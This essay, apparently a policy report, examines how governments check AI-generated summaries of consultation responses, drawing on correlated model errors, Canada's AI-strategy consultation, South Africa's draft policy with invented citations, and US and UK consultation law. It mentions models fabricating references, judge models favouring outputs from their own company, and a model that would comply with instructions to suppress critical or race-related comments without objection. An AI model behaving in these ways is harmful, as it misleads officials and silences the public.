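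A score of 0.8 is much better than that, but CAT's published result of finding 75% of human themes relied on this judge, so it remains somewhat uncertain. DeliberationBank's judge model, which has a correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings, is even less suited to deciding whether one summary omits one person's point. A team that adjusts its judge's instructions should also test the judge on cases that it did not use for the adjustments.

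The human labels may be questionable too. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) describes a study in which an independent expert compares human and model coding without assuming the human consensus is correct. This is fairer than counting every disagreement as a model error, though the expert's judgment is also only one reading.

Judges can also favour models that make the same mistakes as they do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used models in place of an answer key to mark other models' multiple-choice answers. The judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company, because they marked shared wrong answers as correct. They understated the accuracy of models that were better than they were. A department should therefore be wary of using one Gemini model as the only check on another.

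### Scoring the arguments in a summary

*Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) presents a more specific test for summaries of European Parliament debates. For each numbered provision that members were debating, a model identified the arguments that supported or attacked it, both in the debate and in the summary. The researchers then compared the balance of argument in the two texts.

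Each provision starts with a strength of 0.5, and each argument with 0.2. In the simplest case, where all the arguments address the provision directly, n arguments on one side have a combined strength of 1 − 0.8^n. Three supporting arguments therefore have a strength of 0.488 and one opposing argument has 0.2. Half of the difference goes on to the starting value:

strength = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.488 − 0.2) = 0.64

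If the summary leaves out the opposing argument, the strength rises to 0.74. The score can therefore reveal a missing objection even when every sentence in the summary is accurate.

The researchers tested summaries that two Claude models, Sonnet and Haiku, wrote of two debates. All four summaries scored between 0.82 and 0.84 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, but their argument scores differed more. One provision, which called for the EU to continue the Better Regulation programme, had a strength of 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's. Haiku's summary therefore made a contested proposal look almost universally popular.

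However, the score also depends on how many arguments a text contains. With 60 arguments for a provision and 20 against, both combined strengths are close to 1, so the provision's strength is 0.51. A summary with three arguments for and one against represents the debate fairly because it keeps the same balance, but it scores 0.64 and would fail the researchers' test of staying within 0.1 of the original.

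Their simpler measure, the share of arguments in favour, largely avoids this problem. This share averaged 50% in the original, 52% in Sonnet's summary and 65% in Haiku's across the provisions of the debate that included Better Regulation. So Haiku's summary seems to have favoured the proposals, but less than the strength scores suggest.

The model that identified the arguments was also unreliable. It matched human labels for only 68% of pairs of arguments in a separate test, and the human coders' kappa scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.54. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet tested whether readers consider the high-scoring summaries more faithful. For now, the method is better suited to showing a reviewer which provisions to check than to passing or failing a summary. A department could try it on consultation papers, since they also consist of separate proposals.

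### How often different models make the same mistake

Checks between models depend on the models making different mistakes. Suppose two models each misread 10% of responses. If their mistakes are independent, both misread only 1%, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If they misread exactly the same responses, both misread 10%, and the second model adds nothing. Between these extremes, the share that both misread is

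p² + r × p × (1 − p)

where p is each model's error rate and r is the correlation between their errors.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation on a test in which models chose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. But the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. The correlation between leading models' errors and those of smaller open models was only 0.07.

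The table applies these correlations to a yes-or-no question about 40,000 responses, such as whether each writer attached a condition. Each model gives the wrong answer for 4,000 responses.

| Correlation between errors | Both models wrong | First model's errors that the second exposes | Responses on which they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 90% | 7,200 |
| 0.07 | 652 | 84% | 6,696 |
| 0.56 | 2,416 | 40% | 3,168 |
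| 1 | 4,000 | 0% | 0 |

As the models' errors become more correlated, the models disagree less and people have fewer responses to read. An official might take this as a sign of good data, even though the check has become weaker.

A small open model can be a more independent checker, but it also makes more mistakes. The open models in that experiment were right only about 66% of the time. At that accuracy, a checker would expose about 56% of the first model's errors, and people would have to read about 14,000 disputed responses to find them.

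Adding more models gives less protection than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. The usual formula for the equivalent number of independent votes gives

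9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

All nine models gave the same answer for 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers (9%) were wrong. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. A third of the pairs came from those that divided people most, so some of the 29 may be minority readings rather than mistakes. This is still a concern for a consultation, because all the models can agree on a reading that most people reject.

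Disagreement among the nine models was still useful. Their majority vote was wrong on 280 of the 1,000 pairs, and on 251 of these at least one model had given a different answer. Sending every disputed pair to a person would have exposed about 90% of the errors, but the person would have had to read 681 pairs.

Other tests found shared errors. Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. On the Colombian legal questions, models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 between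 human forecasters.

These tasks are different from assigning themes to consultation responses, so a department needs to measure the correlation on its own data. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers, and they used about 100 to choose between voting methods. If a model is wrong 10% of the time, 100 consultation responses would contain only about ten of its errors, so the estimate would be rough. Several hundred responses would be better, and a department could reuse the blind human coding it needs anyway.

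CAT's first version uses only Gemini models. Replacing one with a leading model from another company might make the vote only slightly more independent. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, the average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models.

### When many departments use the same model

If every central department adopts Consult, as the UK government plans, the same misreading could recur in many consultations. For example, if the model tends to miss conditions in responses written in a particular dialect, it could leave out the conditions that the same person sets when commenting on buses, benefits and housing.

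In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas the figure would have been 0.3% if the rankings had been independent and random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, but applying to more firms still helped applicants much less than it would have if the models had shared fewer judgements.

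A shared tool also has advantages. If one department finds that the model drops conditions, engineers can correct the instructions for everyone. Departments can also pool their planted responses and human-coded examples, which would make each new version cheaper to test. But they would need to run those tests before an update reaches all of them, because a new fault would otherwise affect every consultation at once.

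Departments that use the same model can't provide an independent check by running one another's consultation responses through it. They would do better to exchange samples of the original responses and have people code them before seeing any model's answer.

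## Checks by respondents and outsiders before the decision

Most of the checks so far depend on officials, or on researchers they give access to. Respondents, journalists and academics can also check a summary, and they often know things that the department doesn't. The hospice nurse can check whether the parking summary mentions dying patients without drawing a sample, because she knows what she wrote. Outsiders can check more when the department publishes more, and their findings are more useful while the policy can still change.

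Canada's consultation on its national AI strategy shows both. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, asked the public 26 questions in October 2025 and received about 64,600 responses from 11,300 participants. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026), four commercial models sorted them into themes: Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. ISED used the same method to analyse 32 reports by a task force of 28 experts. Officials then wrote a summary using the software's text, some of it "paraphrased or taken directly". They released it in early February 2026, four months before the government announced the strategy.

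### What an outsider needs

| Material | What an outsider can check with it | What ISED made public |
|---|---|---|
| The submissions | Whether anyone made a point that the summary omits | Survey responses and all 32 expert reports |
| The theme list | Whether there was a theme for that point | A description of themes and subthemes, but no list in the summary |
| The mapping | Which responses the software counted under each theme | No mention of theme codes in the catalogue entry for the data |
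| Prompts and model versions | Whether a second run gives the same result | The names of four models, two of them without a version |
| A link from each claim to its responses | Whether those responses support the sentence | No links |

The submissions matter most, because an outsider who has them can redo the analysis and show whether the summary is wrong. She also needs the other materials to show where it went wrong.

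ISED also wrote that human reviewers had ensured "at least a 90% success rate" in sorting responses. The Canadian technology news site BetaKit pointed out in *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* that the department did not explain how it determined success. If the reviewers saw the software's labels first, 90% is less impressive than it would be for blind coding. Even at face value, the figure allows for up to 6,460 wrongly sorted responses. It also applies only to the sorting, so it can't show whether the summary's sentences are fair.

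The outside research experts whom ISED consulted suggested using the task force's reports to refine the search for "meaningful minority opinions". This could help to find an unusual view that a task force member shared, but it is less useful for points that no member made, and there may have been many of those. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa describes an open letter complaining that the task force included no civil society groups or human rights experts.

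### One claim, from the summary back to the responses

According to the first finding in ISED's summary, respondents "strongly emphasized" that Canada has to "attract, retain and develop top AI talent". BetaKit noted that it wasn't clear how many respondents believed this, or who they were. An outsider could find out much of this from the published material.

She would start with the questionnaire, which asked, among other things, what efforts Canada needs to "attract, develop and retain top AI talent". The finding repeats that question almost word for word. Most people who answered will have suggested some way to attract talent, because the question asked for one, and anyone who thought Canada should spend the money elsewhere had to reject the question first. Some of the finding's emphasis therefore probably came from ISED's question.

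Next she would count the answers. The 26 questions averaged about 2,500 responses each, and the average participant answered fewer than six. If the talent question was typical, "respondents" means fewer than a quarter of participants. The dataset would give her the exact number.

She could then read 200 of the answers, chosen at random. At the Department for Transport's rate for careful manual analysis, this would take about 15 hours. Suppose that 120 of the 200 want Canada to do more to attract or keep researchers. The share among all the answers is then probably between 53% and 67%, which would support the finding. But suppose 50 of those 120 want the money to go to training people who already live in Canada, and 40 want faster visas for foreign researchers. The minister would not learn from the finding that these two groups want different things.

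To learn how this happened, she would need the department's records. If the theme list had only one theme for talent, the distinction disappeared during theme generation. If it had separate themes for training and visas, whoever wrote the summary merged them. She would also need the model's original text to see whether "strongly emphasized" came from the model or from an official.

Most of this work would be unnecessary if each finding came with a count and a link, such as "1,500 of 2,480 answers". Departments that use Consult or CAT already store each response next to its themes, so adding the link would take little extra work. The link should also lead to the other 980 answers, because a reader who sees only the supporting responses can't tell whether the rest disagreed.

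When a summary gives no counts, readers look for other clues to what respondents cared about. ISED's headings follow the order of the questionnaire, so AI adoption's place as the second theme doesn't show how much it mattered to respondents. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* took that place as a sign of importance. BetaKit had later searched all the responses for keywords, and found words about economic growth in about 35% of entries, ethical harms in 32%, environmental harms in 27% and productivity in 21%. It suggested that productivity might matter less to people than the summary implied.

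The keyword count is also flawed, because it treats "ethical" and "privacy" as signs of concern about harm. Someone who wants fewer ethical rules would use the same words, and one of ISED's own questions asked how research could remain "ethically grounded". Still, anyone with the dataset can repeat the count and dispute the choice of words, which isn't possible with "strongly emphasized", since that could mean 20% of respondents or 80%.

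### Did the summary soften the experts' advice?

The best-known criticism concerns the experts' advice rather than the public's. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argues in *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026) that the government turned blunt advice into balanced official language. He says the experts consistently wrote that Canada is good at research but bad at turning it into products, and that it is moving too slowly. They disagreed about regulation. Some wanted it quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow deployment and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage. In his view, the summary hides this disagreement and presents every goal as equally important.

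Geist also used AI, which weakens his evidence. He uploaded the 32 reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search tool, and asked for the major themes and areas of disagreement. Asking a model for disagreements makes it more likely to report them, and nobody outside ISED knows what instructions it gave its models. Part of the contrast may therefore come from the instructions. Geist published the ChatGPT summary, but his post quotes no expert and gives no page numbers.

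A comparison with ISED's summary supports some of Geist's points better than others. The summary mentions "risk-averse purchasing behaviours" and a broad consensus on modernising procurement, although Geist writes that readers won't find complaints about slow procurement there. It leaves out the argument, which he found in some of the reports, that grants shield firms from competition, and it lists grants among the recommended investments. Geist is most convincing on regulation. The section on the experts' views about trust describes "widespread support" for safeguards and streamlined rules, and doesn't mention any expert who warned against regulating too broadly.

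People can settle the matter by reading the reports themselves, since one clear warning in one report would prove the omission. BetaKit had a reporter review all 348 pages, according to Pixel Envy's *Engagements on Canada’s Next A.I. Strategy*. Jaxson Khan, a former policy adviser to ISED who looked through some of the reports, concluded that the "diagnosis is often remarkably consistent, but the prescriptions are not", which fits Geist's account.

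Scassa, also a legal scholar, noticed that the public's calls for "meaningful regulation" and strict rules with penalties appear in the body of the summary but not in its conclusion. There she found only "regulatory clarity", streamlined frameworks and a "general consensus" on transparency, audits and AI literacy, which she thought was rather convenient for the government. She overlooked the conclusion's mention of strict liability laws, though it presents them only as a security measure. Geist had noticed the absence of experts who wanted less regulation, whereas Scassa was concerned about citizens who wanted more, and both could be right if the summary drops the views at either end of the range.

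If the summary is softer than the reports, either a model or an official could have softened it. Scassa points out that people slant things without AI too. A department that wants to fix its process needs to know which it was, and only the models' original output and the officials' edits would show that.

Geist also wrote on 4 February that the government had posted the experts' reports but not the survey responses. He seems to have been mistaken. The catalogue entry for the survey data (ISED, 2026) gives a publication date of 2 February, and Scassa confirms that the raw data were available. But the summary mentions the dataset only at the end of its conclusion, and links to the front page of a government portal. If a law professor looking for problems missed the data, ordinary respondents probably missed them too.

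When BetaKit asked the minister's office how the classification had weighted the responses, a spokesperson pointed to the summary and the data file but did not comment on the weighting. The data file is a fair answer to the charge of secrecy, but it doesn't show how the department produced the summary from it.

### South Africa's invented references

South Africa published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026 and gave the public until 10 June to comment. The news outlet News24 then checked the bibliography. At least six of its 67 academic citations did not exist, according to The Next Web. One cited a supposed article on AI and social justice in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*. The journal's managing editor, Louise Simpson, confirmed in a reply reproduced by the AI Incident Database that it had never published an article with that title or by those authors.

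The reference list of *Call for comments on and withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy* dates News24's report to 25 April, 15 days after the draft was published. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft the next day. In SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he called the failure more than "a mere technical issue" because it had compromised the draft's credibility. He thought the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them.

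Journalists noticed problems with the draft's references, and so did Tyronne McCrindle, who runs Article One, an organisation that promotes public participation in government. In *AI Policy Debacle Shows Dangers of Technology Used Without Public Oversight*, he recounts writing to the minister to ask for more time to comment. Days later he heard that the draft cited a journal that didn't exist, so he checked the reference list himself and identified six sources that seemed to be invented. He told the minister about them when he repeated his request.

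McCrindle also asked for copies of the 32 submissions that the government had received on an earlier version of the policy, including some from Microsoft and Huawei, so that he could see how far companies had influenced the draft. Their influence was much harder to check than the false references, which he had found using only the published draft, because only the department had the submissions.

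In the South African case, the false references were in the policy that the government was consulting on, not in an AI summary of the consultation. But the case shows how quickly outsiders can find an error when the document contains everything they need. Checking 67 references at ten minutes each takes about 11 hours, and a reader who suspects just one of them can check it in ten minutes.

### Why an omission is harder to discover

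When a summary omits a view, readers have no statement to look up. To prove the omission, someone has to show that a respondent expressed the view and that no sentence in the summary covers it, even in general terms. Reading every response to Canada's survey would take about 340 hours at 19 seconds each, the median review time in Pathways to Work, or more than 4,800 hours at the rate for careful manual analysis. Even then, officials could reply that they had seen the point and considered it too minor to include.

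This difference distorts the public record of errors. Suppose that government documents in one year contain 10 invented references and 100 serious omissions, and that outsiders discover 90% of the invented references but only 2% of the omissions. The press would report nine invented references and two omissions. A reader would conclude that invention was the bigger problem, although omissions were ten times as common. The real rates are unknown, but a list of scandals can't show that omissions are rare, because most omissions would never be reported.

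The time to discovery is misleading for the same reason. Geist published his criticism within about two days of the date on the Canadian dataset, and News24 took 15 days. In both cases the government had not yet made its final decision. But omissions that nobody has noticed have no discovery time, and leaving them out makes the average look short.

### Asking respondents about their own points

The person who wrote a response can check how it was summarized faster than anyone else. Suppose the ministry in the parking example emails all 40,000 respondents before the decision. Each email shows the respondent's answer, the themes the software assigned to it, and the sentence in the draft summary that covers those themes. The ministry asks each respondent whether these include their main point.

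If each respondent has a 20% chance of replying, the ministry has a 49% chance of hearing from the hospice nurse or one of the two others who made her point. A random sample of 1,000 responses has a 7% chance of including at least one of the three. The nurse can notice that "slow processing" is not what she meant without understanding the model or the theme list.

This is also one of the few checks that can resolve an unverifiable error. The person who wrote "Just do what you did with the bus passes" can explain which decision she was praising. The ministry can't email her if she responded anonymously, but the website could give every respondent a code on submission, which she could later use to see how the software classified her answer.

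The ministry would receive about 8,000 replies. If a tenth of them reported a missing point, officials would have 800 to examine. At five minutes each, that would take about 67 hours and cost about £2,200 at the Department for Transport's implied rate of £33 an hour. Many of the 800 would raise the same points, so the later ones would be quicker to check. If several people reported that the software had dropped the same kind of condition, engineers could rerun the mapping for everyone.

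The email should ask respondents only whether the summary includes their point, however much weight the officials gave it. Asking "Are you happy with the summary?" would invite complaints about the policy. Respondents may also accept a vague theme too readily, as reviewers do when they see a ticked box. It would help if they first restated their main point, as the people who rated summaries for DeliberationBank did with their opinions.

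Officials still have to compare each complaint with the original response, because some people will remember making an argument they never wrote down and others will have changed their minds. A clarification of an ambiguous remark is useful, but a new argument is a late submission. If officials accept late submissions from some people, they should accept them from everyone.

The replies won't give a reliable error rate, because people who feel ignored are more likely to answer. If 10% of those who reply report a missing point, the rate among everyone else could be much lower. It could also be higher, if the model most often misread people who find official emails difficult. To estimate the rate, the ministry could choose 300 respondents at random and phone those who don't reply. That would be slow, and some would still not answer.

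Organised campaigns are another difficulty, because a company that helped thousands of people write submissions could just as easily help them complain about the summary. Officials can limit the damage by checking each reported omission once, whether one person or 20,000 people report it. Requiring the code from the original submission would also stop a campaign from adding new people or arguments after the deadline.

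### Draft summaries and a period for corrections

Respondents who see a summary only after the decision can't correct it in time. A department could publish a draft before deciding, accept corrections for a fixed period and then publish the final version with a list of changes. Each correction should identify a sentence in the draft and a response that it contradicts or leaves out. Someone outside the team that produced the draft should decide on disputed corrections and publish the reason for each refusal.

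South Africa had a somewhat similar procedure for the AI policy itself. UCT Libraries' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) records that the department described its draft as "a work-in-progress" and a point of departure. The department could therefore withdraw it without reversing a decision. If the false references had first appeared in a final policy, officials might already have been spending money on it.

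Canada published its summary before the decision but offered no procedure for correcting it. On its results page, *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, ISED wrote only that it would soon launch a strategy. The prime minister announced the strategy on 4 June (Government of Canada, *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2026), 122 days after the date on the dataset. A four-week correction period would have fitted into that time without delaying the strategy.

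It might still have come too late to have much influence. ISED wrote in the February summary that the submissions were already informing the strategy, which the minister had originally planned to publish by the end of 2025. Officials who have spent weeks drafting from a set of findings won't welcome news that one of them is wrong. The best time for corrections is before drafting starts, although a delay is also most noticeable then.

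The right length for a correction period is hard to determine. Two weeks would have been too short for the South African references, since News24's report appeared on the fifteenth day. Omissions probably take longer to find, because readers have to go through the responses. But a longer period delays the decision, and for a benefit that people need now, even four weeks could do more harm than a small error in the summary. A department could publish each question's results as soon as they are ready, so that readers can begin checking while officials work on the rest.

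Short periods also favour people who are paid to read government documents. Scassa criticised the 30-day consultation itself for this, noting that short deadlines are hard for civil society organisations, small businesses and people with full workloads. The same people would find it hard to check a draft in two weeks. Emailing respondents directly would help, because each would have to read only a few lines.

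South Africa's experience shows how long a serious correction can take. The formal withdrawal of the first draft appeared in the government's official gazette on 12 June, according to ITWeb. *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reports that Malatsi has promised to put a new draft before the Cabinet by March 2027, almost a year after the first one. Deleting six references would have taken an afternoon, but the loss of trust in the rest of the document caused a long delay. Checking the references before publication would have prevented that loss of trust.

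### Publishing the code and data

If a department publishes its code, prompts and data, outsiders can run the analysis again. They can check whether the totals match, and change one instruction to see how much the results depend on it. A successful rerun shows only that the result is repeatable, since a model that drops conditions will probably drop them again. Outsiders can look for such errors by running a different model, or having people code a sample blind, and comparing the results with the department's mapping.

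ISED's disclosure isn't enough for this. Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash are families of models, and successive versions can give different answers to the same prompt. In *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, lists other details ISED left unclear, including the prompts, the criteria for classifying responses, the validation methods and the reason for using four models. Attard-Frost also writes that scientific peer reviewers would severely scrutinise the method. ISED could publish most of this information without revealing anything about the respondents.

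If a department publishes its prompts, people could use them to write responses that mislead the model. Waiting until the consultation has closed protects that consultation, but not later ones that use the same prompts. The department would have to test new versions of the prompts against such attempts anyway.

The responses themselves are harder to publish safely. ISED removed the names, but Attard-Frost warns that the dataset still contains demographic details, descriptions of people's jobs and employers, and personal stories that could identify them. Of the 3,132 respondents who gave their organisation's location, only about two (0.06%) were in the Northwest Territories. If a dataset includes both territory and job, a neighbour could recognise these respondents.

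Responses to a consultation on disability benefits could include details that reveal someone's illness or income. Removing these details protects the respondent but can make the response useless for an audit. For example, "Most of our patients die within six weeks" is a convincing warning because it comes from a hospice nurse. If the department deletes "patients" and her occupation, an outsider can't tell why the point matters. But keeping them may identify her if there is only one hospice in the area.

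A department can publish the theme list, the prompts, the counts and the responses that people agreed to make public, and let a few outside auditors read the remaining responses under a confidentiality agreement. Each respondent could still look up her own answer with her code. The public would have to trust the auditors about the confidential responses, so the department shouldn't choose them alone. A disability organisation and a university could each nominate an auditor. The department should also ask for consent to publication when people submit their responses, because it can't recall a dataset once people have downloaded it.

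## What law and audit rules require

British and American law both require officials to consider what people tell them in a consultation, but neither requires a summary to be accurate in every respect. Courts review the decision, so an error in the summary matters legally if it kept an important point from the decision-maker or if the agency left that point unanswered.

### The American duty to consider and answer comments

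The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires most federal agencies to consider public comments before they issue a final rule. An agency must also respond to every significant comment, as Aida explains in *Ticking the Boxes*, an essay on AI and the comment process. A court can strike down a rule as "arbitrary" or "capricious" if, for example, the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem.

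Roughly speaking, a comment is significant if it makes a point that could require the agency to change the rule. It doesn't matter how many people make the point, so the hospice nurse's warning could be significant even though only three people raised it. The agency can disagree with her, but it has to explain why.

The duty is lighter for form letters. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommends that agencies consider using software to organise comments. Texifter, a company that sells such software, quotes ACUS's advice that the law doesn't require a person to read every copy of an identical or nearly identical comment. This advice is sensible for exact copies, but less so for form letters to which people have added their own words.

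### The 1984 warning about skewed summaries

The best-known judicial warning about comment summaries comes from a dispute over trucking costs. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which then regulated the industry, had required carriers to divide the cost of loading and unloading by weight, so a 200-pound shipment bore twice the cost of a 100-pound one. A new study found that small shipments take more handling time per pound, so the Commission let carriers assign more of the cost to small shipments. Trade associations sued; their members faced several hundred million dollars in possible rate increases.

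In *National Small Shipments Traffic Conference, Inc. v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1984), the associations complained, among other things, that the bureau behind the study had hidden criticism of the study from the commissioners. Four other offices or sections had expressed serious reservations in writing. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted that commissioners may leave the detailed reading to staff, but warned that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach the duty to consider comments. Judge McGowan, writing for the court, recognised a legal right to have comments reach the commissioners in at least summary form before they act. He added in a footnote that negligence or intentional bias could distort a summary.

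The associations still lost. The Commission had published a notice acknowledging that most comments criticised the study, and its final decision answered each concern, so the commissioners had clearly known about the objections. McGowan also noted that courts won't examine officials' private reasoning without strong evidence of bad faith or other misconduct.

A challenger may be unable to see a summary even if it is skewed badly enough to be unlawful. In *Montrose Chemical Corp. v. Train* (1974), the D.C. Circuit let the Environmental Protection Agency withhold two staff summaries that its head had used when deciding to ban uses of the pesticide DDT. The court treated them as part of the agency's internal deliberations, which freedom of information law exempts from disclosure. McGowan later wrote that those summaries had portrayed the evidence inaccurately, but that the ruling did not permit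 staff to distort the record.

### How the warning might apply to AI

Jordan Ascher and John Lewis, lawyers at the policy group Governing for Impact, wrote about an extreme case in which DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, proposed using AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations. The plan allowed a person 12 minutes to review a deregulatory proposal and 0.01 seconds per comment. At that speed, someone would get through 50,000 comments in a little over eight minutes.

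In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency might break the law if it let a model respond to comments and then approved the result without independent human effort. They compare language models to the mathematical models agencies use to set standards. Courts already expect an agency to explain such a model's assumptions and defend its methods. By analogy, an agency would have to explain how it chose and prompted a language model, how it checked the output, and why it considers the results reliable.

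The analogy is strongest when an agency uses the output as evidence, for example to claim that most commenters support a rule. It is weaker when the software only helps staff find letters that they then read. Ascher and Lewis acknowledge that the limits of the 1984 warning are unclear, and they leave open how their standards would apply to agencies that use AI less aggressively.

Aida is more concerned with the purpose of the comment process. In her view, the requirement to answer comments is based on the assumption that people will think about the objections as they write their replies. She imagines a housing agency that uses AI to draft a detailed answer to every comment. The agency would look unusually responsive, although perhaps nobody there had read even the best comments in full. It could also instruct the model to "rebut and reject all critical comments". A junior official given that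 order might develop doubts while writing, but a model probably wouldn't object.

Aida's critics could answer that officials often stop listening once they have published a proposal. She accepts that this may happen but thinks AI could make it worse. She makes a good case for having officials write the replies to important objections themselves, but her argument is a weaker basis for a lawsuit, because a court sees the finished reply and usually can't tell how much thought went into it.

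In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, an April 2026 essay on a Harvard law journal's website, Ascher argues that agencies shouldn't use a model's output if checking it takes as much effort as doing the work themselves. For example, a lawyer can easily check whether a rule is consistent with one court case, but not with every relevant precedent. Ascher thinks it is still unclear whether summarising thousands of comments passes this test, because the only complete check may be to read them all.

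Ascher suggests two checks that take less work. An agency could run the model on the comments from an old rulemaking and compare the results with its own earlier analysis. For a new rule, it could pick out comments it considers significant and see whether the model's summary includes them. Both would catch obvious failures, but the second, like a test with planted submissions, covers only the points officials already recognise as significant. He offers these ideas as good management and says he is not suggesting that courts could enforce them.

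### The reply that agencies have always delegated

Agencies relied on contractors to sort public comments long before they had language models. Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, recalls in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces into categories. ACUS's *Contractors in Rulemaking* (2022) describes sorting comments as one of the relatively simple tasks that agencies give to contractors. ACUS distinguishes these tasks from functions so closely tied to the public interest that only federal employees may perform them.

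The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Discussing Applications of Generative AI to Rule Development and Evaluation* (2024) reports that a participant in a 2023 workshop proposed a similar division for AI, in which software would categorise, filter and summarise comments and people would evaluate their substance. But the two steps are hard to separate, because the filter determines which comments people evaluate. The participants kept returning to the difficulty of defining what it means to consider a comment when AI is involved, and of proving that an agency has done so.

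One contribution to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between* argues that nothing in the Administrative Procedure Act prohibits these tools. If the published rule is well reasoned and answers the significant comments, a court is unlikely to ask how the agency used AI, unless something else suggests the agency relied on it too heavily. If the rule ignores a major concern, the court will strike it down whether a model or a person caused the omission.

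This reply is probably the better prediction of what courts will do. It also means that a court case is a poor way to audit a summary. A model could misfile hundreds of comments without legal consequences if staff happened to find and answer the significant ones. An agency with an excellent summary could still lose because it didn't answer an objection that the summary included.

Critics also worry that nobody can explain how a model reaches its conclusions. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the American trade union federation, told Government Executive that this could be a problem for a court deciding whether an agency had reasoned properly. In Lee's report, Hans van Oostrom of the University of Florida makes a similar point about most current AI systems. But courts can't observe an official's thinking directly either. They can compare the comments with the themes and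 the final rule, which will reveal a missing objection even if nobody can explain how the model works.

Deliberate filtering is a more serious problem. At the same event, Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned that officials could tell a model to ignore every comment mentioning race or gender. Such an instruction would be strong evidence of misconduct, but a challenger would need to obtain it.

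### Requests for records

A member of the public can ask for such records while an agency is still accepting comments. Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* describes how Governing for Impact did this in a comment on a proposed rule about federal employment. The group asked the agency to say whether it had used AI and, if so, to disclose the product, prompts and outputs and explain how staff had used and checked the outputs. Ascher doubts that the law requires agencies to disclose every use of AI. But they probably have to give a reasoned answer to a comment that argues for disclosure, so it makes sense to ask before the comment period closes.

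Freedom of information requests can be slow. In July 2025 Student Defense, a legal advocacy group, asked the US Department of Education whether and how it used AI to analyse comments. The department didn't respond, and the group sued. ML Strategies describes a complaint that accuses several agencies of ignoring similar requests. Both cases concern access to records, so a win in either would not show that an agency had failed to consider a comment.

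A 2022 law requires federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, as Skerry notes in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen. A respondent can learn from an inventory that an agency has a comment-sorting tool, but not how the tool sorted her comment. To learn that, she would need something closer to what Thevenard recommends. In a note described in The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026), Thevenard calls for agencies to publish their prompts and methods and to conduct regular audits.

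### The British duty of conscientious consideration

British courts apply four rules known as the Gunning principles, after a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent. A public body must consult while its proposal can still change, give people enough information to respond intelligently, allow them enough time, and conscientiously take their responses into account when it decides. The UK Supreme Court endorsed these principles in 2014 in a case about council tax support in Haringey, another London borough.

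Conscientious consideration requires an open mind, but the minister doesn't have to follow the majority or read every response, and may rely on officials' summaries. In a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal product kava, the Court of Appeal said that a minister must know, or be told, enough to take into account everything legally essential. An official's knowledge doesn't count as the minister's unless someone passes it on. By the same reasoning, a warning recorded only in Consult's database doesn't count as something the minister knows.

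Omissions are harder to prove under British law than under American law because British law imposes no general duty to publish an answer to every significant response. If the government's report omits the nurse's warning, the minister may still have read about it in a private briefing. A British respondent therefore usually needs internal records to prove an omission, whereas an American commenter can often compare her comment with the published rule.

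### What the Consult record discloses

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's record for the Consult tool in the public register of algorithms, dated 14 May 2025, names the responsible team, describes each step of the process and says that the code is public. It also gives the results of a test in which two policy advisers each reviewed 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior adviser supplied the answers she or he considered correct.

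| Result of the test | Consult | The two advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the same themes as the senior adviser | 62% | 70% to 73% |
| Time taken for the sample | 3 minutes | 6 hours |
| Procedural errors, such as skipped responses | None | Almost 2.5% |

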